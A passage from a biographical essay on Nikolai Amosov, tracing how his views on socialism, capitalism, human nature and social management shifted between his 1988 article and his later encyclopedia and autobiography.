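| Capitalism | Vigorous, but unfit to be humanity's ideal | The basis of a "mature" society |
| Religion | A support for morality | The same |
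| Humanity's prospects | No hope of survival except through science | Survival likely, with heavy losses in poor countries |

### What changed his mind

Amosov's reputation for holding up Western society as the model for the Soviet Union around 1989 only partly fits the 1988 article. He wanted to borrow the separation of powers, contested elections, the secret ballot and term limits, and he admitted that most features of his ideal society already existed in the West. But he rejected capitalism as an ideal, because constant competition was hard on most people and the planet could not sustain so much consumption. He wrote that public ownership was less efficient but that morality mattered more. The reputation fits him better from about 1990. In the *Encyclopedia* he tells Ukraine to go "only to the West", towards the standards of North America.

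One could read Amosov's 1988 article as the most that a careful man could get past an editor. In it he praised the Party's general line and counted himself among those who had kept quiet for fear of losing their work. He had certainly concealed his views on some subjects. He recalled deciding during his first years as a deputy that parliament was a screen for the Party's dictatorship, and he used his immunity to bring back banned books from abroad, which he kept locked up at home. He also remembered that the Communists would not tolerate "biologism", or explaining human behaviour by biology. We can therefore infer little about what he believed from his silence on these subjects before the late 1980s.

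Amosov does seem to have changed his mind about socialism. He says in his autobiography that he had not wanted to exchange it for capitalism, because jobs, pensions, medical care and cheap housing for the poor seemed more important than a free press. He had nothing to gain from admitting this in 2002, and he called the social views in his old article "helpless". He says that the restricted statistics he saw after his election in 1989 convinced him that socialism with a human face was a utopia.

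In 1988 Amosov already believed that people were egoists, that the need for property was in their genes, and that capitalism had firm biological foundations. He still thought human nature should be forced in order to build socialism, because he believed upbringing could change people enough. A few years later he held almost the same view of human nature but called socialism unbiological and therefore unviable. Economic statistics had changed his conclusion, but he attributed it to biology.

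His forecasts from that period had mixed success. In 1988 he warned that the shops would not improve for seven to ten years, when many people hoped it would take only two or three. He also assured readers that no catastrophe threatened the country, but the Soviet Union broke up three years later.

Amosov also changed his mind about control. When he began to model society, he believed correct management could overcome any difficulty. In the *Encyclopedia* he writes that five years of thinking about self-organisation had made him less enthusiastic, and that some problems have no solution because people, groups and states keep responding in ways nobody planned. His proposals for Ukraine reflect this change. He recommends cutting taxes, closing loss-making mines and fighting corruption. He expected economists to call the list childish, and after nearly every measure he explains who will block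 it.

Amosov never quite gave up the older hope, though. In the chapter before the essay, he imagines scientists and scholar-politicians governing states together, with shared computer networks, working models and artificial intelligence. He adds that any realist will smile at this as technocratic raving, then argues that the decoding of the human genome gives grounds for optimism.
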